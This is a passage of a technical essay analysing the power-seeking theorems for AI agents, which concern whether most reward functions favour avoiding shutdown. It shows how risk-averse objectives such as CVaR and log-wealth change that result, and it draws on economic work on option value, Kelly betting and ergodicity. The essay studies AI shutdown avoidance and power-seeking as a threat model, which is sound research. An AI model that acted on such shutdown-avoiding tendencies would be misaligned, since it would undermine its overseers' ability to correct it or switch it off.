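In the yard, each gate has its own pair of rooms, so an extra gate gives the agent another chance to avoid a bad outcome. Extra options don't give this protection if they all share the same risk. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. All else equal, random desires make an expected-utility maximiser more likely to play at the start, because playing can lead to more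 choices. This is one reason Gallow distinguishes a leaning towards later choices from a leaning towards survival.

A simplified version has one round. If the agent survives, it picks one of m outcomes and keeps it. The safe option, death and the m outcomes have independent uniform rewards, so an agent may prefer death. An agent that maximises expected reward plays with probability 1/12 + 5m/(6(m + 1)), which is 71% for m = 3 and approaches 92% as m grows.

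An agent that maximises CVaR at level 1/6 values playing at the reward of death or that of the best later outcome, whichever is lower. It plays with probability

½ − 1/((m + 1)(m + 2))

This is 45% for m = 3 and stays below one half however large m becomes, because playing can never be worth more than the reward of death, which exceeds the safe option's reward only half the time. Adding later options therefore cannot restore a majority when all of them lie behind the same risk and the agent is this cautious.

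Gallow also doubts that either leaning makes a superintelligent AI likely to exterminate humanity, the conclusion his paper examines. A plan to do so might depend on how people respond, in which case it would leave more to chance than the alternatives. A future without people might also contain fewer decisions for the AI, since agents tend to force choices on one another. Thorstad uses this second point to argue against the step from preserving options to disempowering humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that both philosophers mainly find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking and don't claim to have shown that it is false.

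### When a risky option is almost a copy

The power-seeking theorems do not settle the choice between shutdown and the yard. No gate lets the agent stay in one room with certainty, so the yard contains neither an exact copy of shutdown nor one of the less dispersed copies that would preserve the guarantee. Turner and colleagues anticipate this kind of difficulty, noting that irregular stochasticity can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet. They hope future work will cover sets of options that are "almost similar", and they expect their key conclusions to generalise.

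We can test that expectation by making the gates nearly certain. Suppose each of two gates usually leads to its main room, but with a small probability ε leads to a spare room instead. If ε is zero, each gate matches shutdown exactly and staying active wins in 2/3 of draws. For an agent that maximises expected reward, this share falls only gradually as ε rises, and never below 37/60, its value when each gate is an even coin toss.

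For a CVaR agent, the effect depends on how ε compares with the risk level α. If the spare room is worse than the main one, the slip makes up a fraction p = ε/α of the worst cases that the agent averages. If the spare room is better, the slip drops out, provided that the main room fills the worst α of cases. As long as ε is at most α and α is at most 1 − ε, staying active wins with probability

(40 − 15p + 2p² + p³)/60

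This falls from 2/3 at p = 0 to 7/15 at p = 1, dropping below 1/2 once p exceeds about 0.78.

With a 5% slip, an agent at level 0.5 still favours staying active in 64% of draws. In the same environment, an agent at level 0.05 favours staying active in only 47%, because it judges each gate by the worse of its two rooms. Any extension of Theorem 6.13 to almost similar options would therefore need a tolerance that shrinks as the agent becomes more cautious.

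## Do more options mean less risk, and what is an extra option worth?

More options do not always mean less risk. If risk means variance, the best of several options can be riskier than a single one. An agent with a monotone objective still loses nothing from a free extra option, as long as it sees every payoff before it chooses. How much the option is worth to the agent depends on its caution and on the payoffs. When payoffs have a lower limit, one more independent option is worth very little to an extremely cautious agent.

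The branch comparisons in the previous section counted how often an agent prefers the option-rich side. A price measures how much it gains there.

### The variance of the best option

Suppose an agent has n options whose payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution. It sees every payoff before choosing and takes the highest. The table compares uniform payoffs between 0 and 1 with exponential payoffs, which average 1 and have no upper limit.

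| Options | Uniform: mean | Uniform: variance | Exponential: mean | Exponential: variance | Exponential: average shortfall below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1/12 (0.083) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/18 (0.056) | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3/80 (0.038) | 1.83 | 1.36 | 0.084 |

With uniform payoffs, extra draws bring the best payoff closer to the upper limit of 1, so it varies less. Exponential payoffs have no upper limit, and each extra draw is another chance of an unusually large payoff. The variance of the best of n draws is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which rises with every draw.

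This extra variance does no harm because it comes from good outcomes. The last column shows how far the payoff falls short of 1 on average, counting higher payoffs as no shortfall. This average drops by more than half with each extra option.

### Why a free option is welcome

The best of several payoffs is never lower than the first one, so a monotone objective cannot rank it lower. Its quantiles are never lower either. If a single payoff is at or below t with probability F(t), the best of n independent payoffs is at or below t with probability F(t)ⁿ. Taking the best of two uniform draws instead of a single draw raises the 10th percentile from 0.10 to 0.32 and the median from 0.50 to 0.71. CVaR, the entropic objective and log-wealth also rise.

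Approximating the entropic objective as the mean minus β/2 times the variance can make an extra option look harmful when it helps. With exponential payoffs and β = 10, going from one option to two lowers the approximation from −4 to −4.75 but raises the true value from 0.24 to 0.42.

An agent that actually maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance can refuse a free option. Suppose a ticket pays 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. With a penalty of 0.025 times the variance, one ticket is worth 10 − 22.5 = −12.5. The better of two independent tickets pays 100 with probability 0.19, so it is worth 19 − 38.5 = −19.5. An agent that expects to take the better ticket would therefore refuse the second one, because its objective is not monotone, meaning that a payoff that is never lower and sometimes higher can still score worse.

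The second option has value only because we assume the agent sees the payoffs before choosing. If it had to choose without seeing them, a second option with the same distribution would add nothing, since either choice would give the same gamble. Seeing the payoffs also removes the problem of changing plans, because the agent no longer faces any risk when it chooses.

### The price of a second option

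The test gamble from the beginning gives an even chance of 100 or 0. If the agent gets a second, independent gamble of the same kind and keeps the better result, its chance of ending with nothing falls from ½ to ¼ and its mean payoff rises from 50 to 75. A risk-neutral agent would therefore pay up to 25 for the second gamble. For an agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.5, the value rises from 0 to 50, so it would pay up to 50. At level 0.25, the agent would pay nothing, because it considers only the worst quarter of outcomes, and both gambles fail in a quarter of cases.

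(For CVaR and the entropic objective, the gain in value equals the highest price the agent would pay, because a sure cost lowers the value by exactly that cost.)

With uniform payoffs, the u-quantile of the best of n draws is u to the power 1/n. Averaging it over the worst fraction α gives

CVaR_α(best of n) = n/(n + 1) × α^(1/n)

The second option therefore adds (2/3)√α − α/2. This is 1/6 for a risk-neutral agent (α = 1), rises to a maximum of 2/9 at α = 4/9, and returns to 1/6 at α = 1/9. Below α = 1/9, the second option is worth less to the agent than to a risk-neutral one. Its value under the entropic measure follows a similar curve, starting near 0.167 for very small β, peaking at about 0.193 when β is near 3.6, and falling to 0.039 at β = 100.

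Other distributions give different curves. The table adds exponential payoffs and standard normal payoffs, which have no lower limit.

| CVaR level | Uniform | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.564 |
| 0.44 | 0.222 | 0.361 | 0.723 |
| 0.1 | 0.161 | 0.189 | 0.912 |
| 0.01 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.128 |

When payoffs are exponentially distributed, even slight caution lowers the value of a second draw, because a second draw helps most when payoffs are already high. If payoffs are normally distributed instead, that value grows without limit as caution increases. A single normal payoff can be arbitrarily bad, but with two draws a disaster is much less likely because both would have to be terrible.

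An extra independent option is nearly worthless to an extremely cautious agent only if payoffs have a minimum that every option can reach. The worst outcome is then the same with two options as with one. This is the relevant case for POWER, which Turner and colleagues define only for reward distributions with bounded support.

Even then, the value of an extra option falls only in absolute terms. At level 0.01, the second uniform option adds 0.062, but that raises the total value from 0.005 to 0.067, more than thirteen times as much. The third option adds 0.095, more than the second. For a risk-neutral agent, each new option adds less than the one before (0.167, then 0.083, then 0.05), but a very cautious agent may gain little until it has several options.

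Under the log-wealth objective, the price an agent would pay for an extra option can be much lower than the gain from having it. To an agent with no other wealth, one uniform payoff is worth a sure 0.37 and the better of two is worth 0.61. Yet this agent would pay nothing in advance for the second option, because at any positive price, both payoffs might turn out to be lower than the price and leave it with less than nothing.

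### Shared shocks and fallbacks

These values all assume that the options are independent. Suppose a shock with a probability of 5% reduces every option's payoff to 0. A second uniform option is then worth 5% less to a risk-neutral agent. At level 0.1, where the agent counts only the worst 10% of cases, the shock makes up half of those cases, and the option's value falls from 0.161 to 0.063. At level 0.05 or below, the shock makes up all the cases that count, so adding a second option, or even a hundredth, is worth nothing.

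Options that do well in each other's bad cases have the opposite effect. If the first option pays X and the second pays 1 − X, the better one always pays at least ½. The second option then adds ½ − α/4, which grows as the agent becomes more cautious.

| CVaR level | Same payoff as the first | Independent, with a shared 5% shock | Independent | Opposite payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
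| 0.44 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.389 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.161 | 0.475 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.498 |

A modest but certain fallback can have much the same effect. A sure payoff of 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the mean of a uniform option. At level 0.01, it adds 0.195, and the agent prefers the uniform option with this fallback, worth 0.2, to a choice among three uniform options, worth 0.16. The number of options is therefore a poor guide to what a cautious agent wants, because such an agent cares much more about whether at least one option remains acceptable when the others fail.

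### POWER with CVaR over goals

The formula n/(n + 1) × α^(1/n) also describes a version of POWER that uses CVaR in place of the average over reward functions. For independent uniform rewards, Turner and colleagues calculate an ordinary POWER of 1/2 for a terminal state and 2/3 for a state from which the agent can settle in either of two states. These values are the average of one draw and the average of the better of two draws. With CVaR, they become α/2 and 2√α/3.

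The cautious party is now the observer, who does not know the agent's goal and averages only over the fraction α of goals for which the agent would obtain the least. The agent's behaviour does not change.

This differs sharply from the last section, which made the agent itself risk-averse by replacing the expected return inside POWER with CVaR. The table shows both cases, using CVaR at level 0.5 for agents that care about long-run average reward.

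| What the state offers | Standard POWER | CVaR over chance, mean over goals | Mean over chance, CVaR over goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain room | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A coin toss between two rooms | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A free choice of two rooms | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

A cautious agent prefers the certain room to the coin toss. A cautious observer of a risk-neutral agent prefers the toss, because it gives most goals a middling expected reward, while a single room is very bad for some goals. CVaR over goals is therefore higher when chances are spread across outcomes, even though the agent has no control in either state.

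CVaR also depends on how the reward functions are scaled. A reward function that assigns 0.1 to one room and 0.05 to the other counts as a bad case, even if the agent reaches the room it prefers. Multiplying all its rewards by ten would move the goal out of the worst group without changing the agent's behaviour. Ordinary POWER depends on scale too, but with CVaR the scale also determines which goals are included. Measuring the goals that an environment serves badly would first require putting the reward functions on a common scale.

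One published measure of power treats goals in the opposite way. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system should promote the power of the people around it. To measure a person's power, they take the probability of attaining each possible goal (discounted for delay), apply an exponent above 1 to each probability, add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. They suggest 2 as the natural exponent. An exponent above 1 gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably.

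For example, suppose a person chooses between two buttons. If each button leads to a certain outcome, the person can attain either of two goals for sure and has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If each button instead tosses a coin between two outcomes, the person can attain any of four goals with probability ½. The squares of these four probabilities add up to 1, so the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. CVaR at level 0.5 over the four goals reverses this ranking, giving 0 to the certain pair and ½ to the coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham build in aversion to inequality between people and to risk about the future, but not to differences in how attainable one person's goals are.

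### Uncertain future tastes

In economics, the agent itself often averages over goals because it is unsure what it will want later. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies choices among opportunity sets, or menus, from which a person later picks one item. In this theory, a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined can be strictly better than either. Someone who already knows the best item gains nothing from the rest, but a diner who may want either fish or meat tomorrow does better to book a restaurant that serves both.

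Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, describes Kreps's decision maker as someone with uncertain beliefs about their future tastes. As Sadowski writes it, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ μ(s) × max u_s(x), with the sum over tastes s and the maximum over items x in A

Here μ(s) is the weight on taste s, and u_s(x) is the utility of item x to someone with that taste. The formula has the same form as POWER, with reward functions in place of tastes and policies in place of menu items. In Kreps's model, though, the person choosing the menu does not yet know which taste will apply, so the uncertainty affects that choice.

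Some AI designs also put the agent in this position. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), models an AI that does not know its objective at first and later learns it from a human. The AI maximises expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. If it maximised CVaR over them instead, the curve for the value of a second option would show how much the AI itself values flexibility.

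Choices among menus alone are not enough to determine how averse a person is to uncertainty about tastes. Sadowski notes that existing models of this type cannot separate tastes from beliefs. Doubling a taste's utilities and halving its weight leaves every menu's value the same. Aversion to taste risk can be absorbed into the utilities in a similar way. Applying an increasing, concave function to every utility, as an exponential or logarithmic objective does, leaves the best item for each taste unchanged and gives another formula of Kreps's form with different utilities.

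CVaR does not fit the formula, because under CVaR an item sometimes adds value only in combination with another. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want meat or vegetables and judges a menu by CVaR at level 0.5, which is the menu's value under the worse of the two moods.

| Item | Value when the diner wants meat | Value when the diner wants vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Plain salad | 0 | 1 |
| Fine salad | 0 | 2 |
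| Steak | 3 | 0 |

Adding the fine salad to a menu with only the plain one leaves the menu's value at 0. If the menu also has steak, adding the fine salad raises the value from 1 to 2. This cannot happen in Kreps's formula. If every taste has positive weight, an item that adds nothing to a menu is no better under any taste than the best item already there, so it still adds nothing when the menu grows.

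Later work kept the expectation but changed other assumptions. Nehring (1999) studied acts that lead to different opportunity sets in different states of the world, and derived the expected value of the best available item from a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, used a richer set of choices to show that the person's possible future preferences are essentially unique. They also let the person prefer commitment in some contingencies, which Kreps ruled out by assuming that larger menus are never worse. The CVaR agent that would pay to remove a gamble it expects to take has this kind of preference for commitment.

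### Irreversible choices

Waiting lets an agent keep an option while learning more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this idea to wild land that a planner can develop now or later but cannot restore. Their planner is risk-neutral and expects to learn more about the benefits of preservation. They showed that a planner who ignores this prospect undervalues preservation. The missing amount is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD also credits Claude Henry with the idea, because he wrote about the "irreversibility effect" in 1974 as well.

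Suppose developing a piece of land now is worth 60 for certain, and developing it next year is worth 40 for certain. Preserving it is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and the planner will learn which by next year. If the planner couldn't learn this, waiting would be worth 50 on average, so the planner should develop now. Because the planner can decide after learning it, waiting is worth (100 + 40)/2 = 70 on average, so a risk-neutral planner should wait. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it, which is 70 − 50 = 20.

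Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proved that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision but is never smaller. Here the information raises the value of the planner's best plan from 60 to 70, so it is worth 10 in the whole decision, compared with the quasi-option value of 20.

A planner who maximises CVaR at level 0.5 instead develops at once, since waiting is worth only 40 by that measure. The information also has no value to this planner, because it improves only the good half of cases.

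Risk aversion can also favour waiting. Suppose building a plant now pays 120 or 0 with even odds, and leaving the land alone pays a sure 20. If the planner waits to learn which case applies, a late plant pays 90 in the good case, and the planner leaves the land alone in the bad one. A risk-neutral planner builds now, since 60 is more than 55. The CVaR planner waits, since building now is worth 0 to it and waiting is worth 20. Whether caution raises or lowers the value of waiting therefore depends on which choice protects against the bad case. (In environmental economics, "option value" can also mean a premium that risk-averse people pay to secure future access, which is a different quantity from Arrow and Fisher's.)

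Both examples offer only a few choices. Hanemann warns that some conclusions need to change when the planner can choose any level of development. Larry Epstein examined the more general problem in 1980 and showed that expecting better information can lead a decision maker to keep less flexibility.

Saving is a good example because savings keep future choices open. Suppose a household has 6 to spend over three periods and will receive either 0 or 4 more, with equal probability, in the last one. It can save and borrow without interest, and it maximises the expected sum of −exp(−consumption) over the periods. If it learns the amount only in the last period, it saves 3.78 in the first. If it expects to learn the amount one period earlier, it saves 3.62. It needs a smaller reserve in the second case because, if it will receive nothing, it can spread the cut in spending over two periods.

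### When to exercise an option to invest

Real-options theory studies a similar problem in business, where a firm can pay a fixed cost at any time to start an irreversible project. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how this approach relates to quasi-option value. In the standard model, the firm can trade assets that move exactly with the project's value, so it can hedge all the risk and its owner's risk aversion doesn't affect the decision. Greater volatility then makes waiting more valuable, because the firm gains if the project's value rises and can decline to invest if it falls.

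Henderson (2007), in *Valuing the option to invest in an incomplete market*, studies an entrepreneur who can hedge only part of the risk. The entrepreneur has exponential utility with risk aversion γ and receives a single payoff V on investing, at a cost of K. A biotechnology company that develops a drug technology and sells it to a larger firm is in roughly this position. The entrepreneur can trade an asset whose correlation with V is ρ, which reduces the effective risk aversion to g = γ(1 − ρ²). The best plan is to invest when V first reaches a threshold V*, which solves

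V* − K = (1/g) × ln(1 + gV*/β)

The number β depends on the project's expected growth and volatility and on the hedging asset. A lower β makes it worth waiting longer. In one of Henderson's examples, K = 1, ρ = 0.75 and β = 2.25. A well-diversified manager who is indifferent to the unhedged risk waits until V reaches 1.8. The formula gives thresholds of 1.63 for γ = 1, 1.29 for γ = 10 and 1.20 for γ = 20.

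Risk aversion therefore makes the entrepreneur invest earlier and lowers the value of the option. Waiting exposes the entrepreneur to changes in V, while investing locks in the current payoff. With γ = 10, an entrepreneur who waits for the diversified manager's threshold loses about half of the option's value. The entrepreneur's own threshold still stays above K at every level of risk aversion, so some waiting is always worthwhile.

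Risk aversion can also lead someone to invest who otherwise never would. If β is between 0 and 1, the diversified manager always prefers to wait for a higher V. A risk-averse entrepreneur invests once V reaches a finite threshold, which is 1.33 when β = 0.5, γ = 10, K = 1 and no hedge is available. In this range of β, Henderson finds that greater volatility can lower both the threshold and the option's value, contrary to the standard model. *Real options, risk aversion and markets* finds that even risk tied to the wider market can speed up investment and reduce the option's value.

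These results depend on receiving the whole payoff at once. Henderson reports that Miao and Wang, who also study an investor with exponential utility and risks that the market cannot hedge, likewise find that the investor invests earlier for a single payoff. When the project pays out over time, they find that the unhedged risk can delay investment. Investing then exposes the investor to the project's risk, whereas investing for a single payoff ends that exposure.

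## What does the possibility of ruin change?

A risk of ruin can make most reward functions favour shutdown over continuing, which reverses the usual result. This can happen when ruin is a payoff that any state might have, the agent cannot avoid it, and the agent is cautious enough. If the agent can avoid the ruinous state, most reward functions again favour continuing. The same is true if the loss is finite and the agent cares only about long-run growth.

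### Ruin as structure and ruin as payoff

Ruin is an outcome from which the agent cannot recover. In an MDP this can mean two different things.

Structural ruin means entering a terminal state, where the agent loses its options but may still get a high reward. Corollary 6.14, the result about avoiding shutdown, already covers this case. An agent that maximises average reward and could settle elsewhere tends to avoid structural ruin even if it isn't risk-averse. Turner and colleagues point out that in the full game of Pac-Man, a player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most are very different from the game's score.

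Payoff ruin means losing all of one's wealth. Suppose each state again multiplies the agent's wealth by a growth factor, and one state has a factor of zero. A single visit to that state leaves the agent with zero wealth permanently. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) describes zero wealth as an absorbing state, one that an agent can reach but not escape. The agent may still be able to visit every state it could visit before, so a map of reachable states shows no loss of options, even though none of those states can change its wealth.

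Rearranging the rewards can change which states cause payoff ruin, meaning a growth factor of zero. It cannot change which states are terminal, because the environment determines the exits from each state, so a terminal state stays terminal throughout an orbit. The logarithm of a zero growth factor is minus infinity, which the original theorems do not allow as a reward.

### One unavoidable visit

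Suppose an agent can shut down permanently or continue. If it continues, it spends one step in one of m rooms, chosen at random, and can then settle in any of them. The m rooms and shutdown all have different rewards.

An agent that maximises average reward ignores the single step. Continuing is best unless shutdown has the highest reward, so continuing is best in m/(m + 1) of the permutations. This matches the m-to-one majority in Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem 3.6, because one can swap shutdown with each of the m rooms.

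Now suppose the rewards are growth factors, exactly one of which is zero, and the agent maximises expected log-wealth. If shutdown has the zero, stopping means certain ruin, so the agent continues. If one of the m rooms has it, continuing carries a 1/m chance of ruin. The expected log-wealth of continuing is then minus infinity, so the agent shuts down, however good the other rooms are. Continuing is therefore best in only 1/(m + 1) of the permutations.

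With three rooms, the number of deals that favor continuing falls from 18 out of 24 to 6. With ten rooms, the share falls from 10/11 to 1/11. Extra rooms make ruin less likely on any one trip, but this agent cares only whether ruin is possible, and extra rooms make it more likely that the zero is in a room rather than at shutdown. If two factors are zero, at least one room is always ruinous, so continuing is never strictly better.

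If the agent can choose the first room, it goes straight to the best one, and a zero in another room does no harm. Continuing is then best in m/(m + 1) of the permutations, the same majority as in the original case.

The majority also returns if the worst growth factor is merely tiny. Suppose shutdown has a factor of 1.05 and the three rooms have 1.10, 1.02 and ε. Passing through the third room costs a fixed amount of log-wealth, which the faster growth in the best room eventually repays:

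| Worst factor (ε) | Steps before continuing is better |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 101 |
| 10⁻¹² | 200 |
| 0 | Never |

For an agent that cares only about long-run growth, the share of permutations that favour continuing is m/(m + 1) for every positive ε and drops to 1/(m + 1) when ε is zero. Over any fixed number of steps, a small enough ε has the same effect as zero.

These counts let ruin fall on any state with equal frequency, but an observer may know where it is. Turner and Tadepalli allow for such knowledge by counting only those members of an orbit that belong to a permitted set. With three rooms, the number of deals in which a log-wealth agent continues is:

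| | Ruin anywhere | Ruin fixed at shutdown | Ruin fixed in one room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance picks the first room | 6 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The agent picks the first room | 18 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

If shutdown is the ruinous state, avoiding ruin also keeps the agent's options open. But if the agent might have to pass through a room containing ruin to reach more options, the two goals conflict, and the agent always chooses to avoid ruin.

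### Which step of the proof fails

The proof for law-invariant objectives still works with values of minus infinity because it only compares values, and minus infinity is less than every real number. The pairing of reward functions remains valid as long as no state is infinitely good.

The copy condition fails. Shutting down produces one certain run, which stays in the same state from the first step onwards. When chance picks the first room, every policy that continues begins with a lottery over m rooms, so none matches that run under any relabelling. With real-valued rewards, this difference does not matter for Corollary 6.14, because a single visit has zero weight in an average over infinitely many steps and so has no effect. But the actual growth rate of a ruined run is minus infinity, and zero times minus infinity is undefined.

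When the agent picks the first room, it can enter any room immediately and stay there, so swapping that room with shutdown gives an exact copy. The m-to-one guarantee then holds for log-wealth even if some growth factors are zero.

### Which agents give up the majority

The majority can reverse even if the agent doesn't regard ruin as infinitely bad. Suppose there are three rooms, the first picked by chance, and the growth factors are 0, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.10. The agent now applies its objective to its final wealth after a very large number of steps.

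| Objective | Deals that favour continuing |
|---|---|
| Expected wealth | 18 of 24 |
| Expected square root of wealth | 18 of 24 |
| CVaR, level above 1/3 | 18 of 24 |
| CVaR, level 1/3 or below | 6 of 24 |
| Expected log-wealth | 6 of 24 |
| Entropic, any positive coefficient | 6 of 24 |

When the zero is in a room, a third of the runs that continue end with nothing. CVaR at level 1/3 or below averages only those runs, so it values continuing at zero. The entropic objective values any gamble with a one-in-three chance of nothing at (ln 3)/β or less, and the wealth from shutting down eventually exceeds that limit. Both objectives therefore reverse the majority, as log-wealth does, even though they give ruin a finite value.

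The square root and the logarithm belong to one family of utility functions, which Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, calls the most commonly used in economics:

u(x) = x^(1 − a)/(1 − a), or ln x when a = 1

The number a is the agent's relative risk aversion, which is ½ for square-root utility. If a is below 1, the utility of zero wealth is finite, and enough growth in the surviving runs makes up for the ruined ones. If a is 1 or more, zero wealth has a utility of minus infinity. In the deal where shutdown gets the 1.05 and a room gets the zero, an agent that maximises expected wealth prefers continuing if there are at least 10 steps. The square-root agent needs at least 19, and the log-wealth agent always shuts down. When Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738, he mentioned that a square root would also work (Peters, 2019, *The Ergodicity Problem in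 Economics*), but the two have opposite implications for an agent that faces ruin.

### A bid that may end in shutdown

In the next example, the danger is shutdown, a terminal state. An agent can settle in a safe state or bid for a choice between two rooms. The bid succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in shutdown. The four final states have rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent applies its objective to its long-run average reward.

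This is one-round Russian roulette again, with two outcomes to choose from after survival and a 10% risk instead of 1 in 6. Under expected reward, the bid is better in 65% of draws (0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2).

Under CVaR at level 0.1, the agent again judges the bid by the worse of shutdown and the better room. With m = 2, the earlier formula shows that it favours the bid in ½ − 1/12 = 5/12 of cases, or about 42%. Only the ranking of the four rewards matters to this agent, so for any four distinct rewards, it favours the bid in 10 of the 24 ways to assign them to the outcomes and the safe state in 14. When the rewards are the numbers 1 to 4, an agent that maximises expected reward favours the bid in 16 of the assignments and the safe state in 8.

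The share stays as high as 5/12 because shutdown is only structural ruin here. Its reward is a draw like any other, and in half of all draws it beats the safe state. The next table also shows what happens if shutdown always has the worst possible payoff, which is a reward of 0, or a growth factor of 0 for the log-wealth agent. (The other growth factors are uniform between 0 and 2.)

| Objective | Shutdown's payoff is random | Shutdown's payoff is always 0 |
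|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 65% | 60% |
| CVaR, level 0.5 | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| CVaR, level 0.2 | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| CVaR, level 0.1 | 41.7% | 0% |
| Log-wealth | 62.7% | 0% |

For CVaR, the effect of a possible shutdown depends on the ratio of its probability to the agent's risk level. If shutdown's payoff is random, the agent bids in most draws as long as its risk level is more than 1.5 times the probability of shutdown. If the payoff is always 0, the level must be more than 4 times that probability. When the probability falls from 10% to one in a million, an agent at level 0.1 bids in almost exactly 2/3 of draws in both cases.

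The log-wealth agent is nearly risk-neutral when shutdown's growth factor is random, but it never bids if that factor is zero, even if the risk of shutdown is one in a million. A zero in one of the two rooms doesn't deter it, because it can choose the other. Suppose the growth factors are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The agent then bids in 16 of the 24 deals. Changing the 1 to a 0 lowers the count to 12. In all four deals that change, the zero falls on shutdown, the only bad state that the agent cannot avoid after bidding.

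### Kelly's betting rule

The log-wealth objective owes much of its appeal to a rule for gamblers. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over a private wire and can bet on them at even money. Each tip is right with probability q. Betting everything every time maximises expected capital, but one wrong tip leaves the gambler broke, and sooner or later a wrong tip will come. Kelly therefore considered a gambler who always bets a fixed fraction ℓ of current capital. In the long run, capital grows at the rate

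G = q log(1 + ℓ) + (1 − q) log(1 − ℓ)

The growth rate is highest when ℓ = 2q − 1. If tips are right 60% of the time, the gambler should bet 20% of capital. After ten bets, a gambler who stakes everything each time has 6.2 times the starting capital on average, but a 99.4% chance of having nothing. A Kelly gambler, who bets 20% each time, has 1.5 times the starting capital on average, typically about 1.2 times, and never goes broke. Unless the tips are always right, the growth rate falls to minus infinity as ℓ approaches 1.

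Kelly's rule prevents ruin but not large losses. With tips that are right 99% of the time, it recommends betting 98% of capital, so a single wrong tip leaves the gambler with 2%. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) lists extremely large bets on favourable short-term opportunities among the strategy's bad properties.

Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of how the gambler values money. He recognised that the best strategy changes if the game stops after a set number of bets, because it then depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune. It also changes if the gambler gets one dollar a week to bet and cannot reinvest his winnings. He should then maximise his expected winnings on each bet. Losing the dollar isn't ruin, because he gets another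 one next week. This resembles the setting of the original theorems, in which rewards add up and a bad step does not shrink later ones.

### The ergodicity argument

Peters builds a general theory of choice on the same reasoning. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time along a single run equals its expected value. Wealth that grows by multiplication is not ergodic. His main example has the same odds as the casino discussed earlier, where expected wealth grows but almost every player's wealth shrinks over time. He objects that an expected value averages over parallel copies of a person, who can't share their winnings. He proposes that individuals maximise the growth rate of their wealth, which is ergodic.

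Repeated exposure to ruin is an extreme case of this gap. If each round carries a 10% risk of losing everything, fewer than one run in ten survives 22 rounds, and eventually every run is ruined. Expected wealth still grows without limit if survivors gain more than about 11% per round. An agent that maximises the growth rate of a single run refuses such a gamble.

The argument gives less support for refusing the bid in the previous example, because the agent makes that bid only once. Nine runs in ten lead to a choice of rooms and one leads to shutdown, and the growth rates of these runs never converge. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that their methods give little insight into gambles that are not part of any process over time. A log-wealth agent still refuses a one-off risk of ruin, but because of its utility function.

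Peters and Gell-Mann also defend logarithmic utility against an older objection. Karl Menger argued in 1934 that utility must be bounded, since otherwise a lottery with fast-growing prizes could be worth any price. They reply that an agent with log utility will never pay more than its wealth plus the smallest prize, because paying more could bankrupt it. Whether an agent refuses every risk of ruin depends only on the lower end of its utility function. For example, an agent with utility −1/x, where x is wealth, also refuses every such risk, even though its utility never rises above zero.

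### The economists' reply

Economists reply that maximising growth is the same as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, and that an agent need not have that function. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, Samuelson (1971) rejected the idea that maximising the geometric mean at each stage will at least approximately maximise expected utility if the sequence is long enough. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he accepted that an investor who maximises expected log wealth will almost certainly end up richer than he will, but that strategy would not suit Samuelson's own tastes for risk.

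Toda shows the overlap in a standard investment problem, in which an investor divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. The best share for the risky asset is its expected excess return divided by the product of its variance and the investor's risk aversion, a. The formula for the share that maximises growth is the same but omits a, so the two shares are equal only when a = 1. With an excess return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the growth maximiser puts everything in the risky asset, while an investor with a = 4 puts in a quarter. Toda concedes that this criticism will not persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility.

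Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, add that expected utility theory doesn't assume anything about ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, including those for a decision that one person makes only once. They also give an example in which maximising growth seems plainly wrong. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10, except for a one-in-10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Almost everyone would choose B, which leads to $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, while A leaves a small fraction of a cent. But A has the higher expected growth rate, because B's tiny chance of near-ruin outweighs its likely gains in the average.

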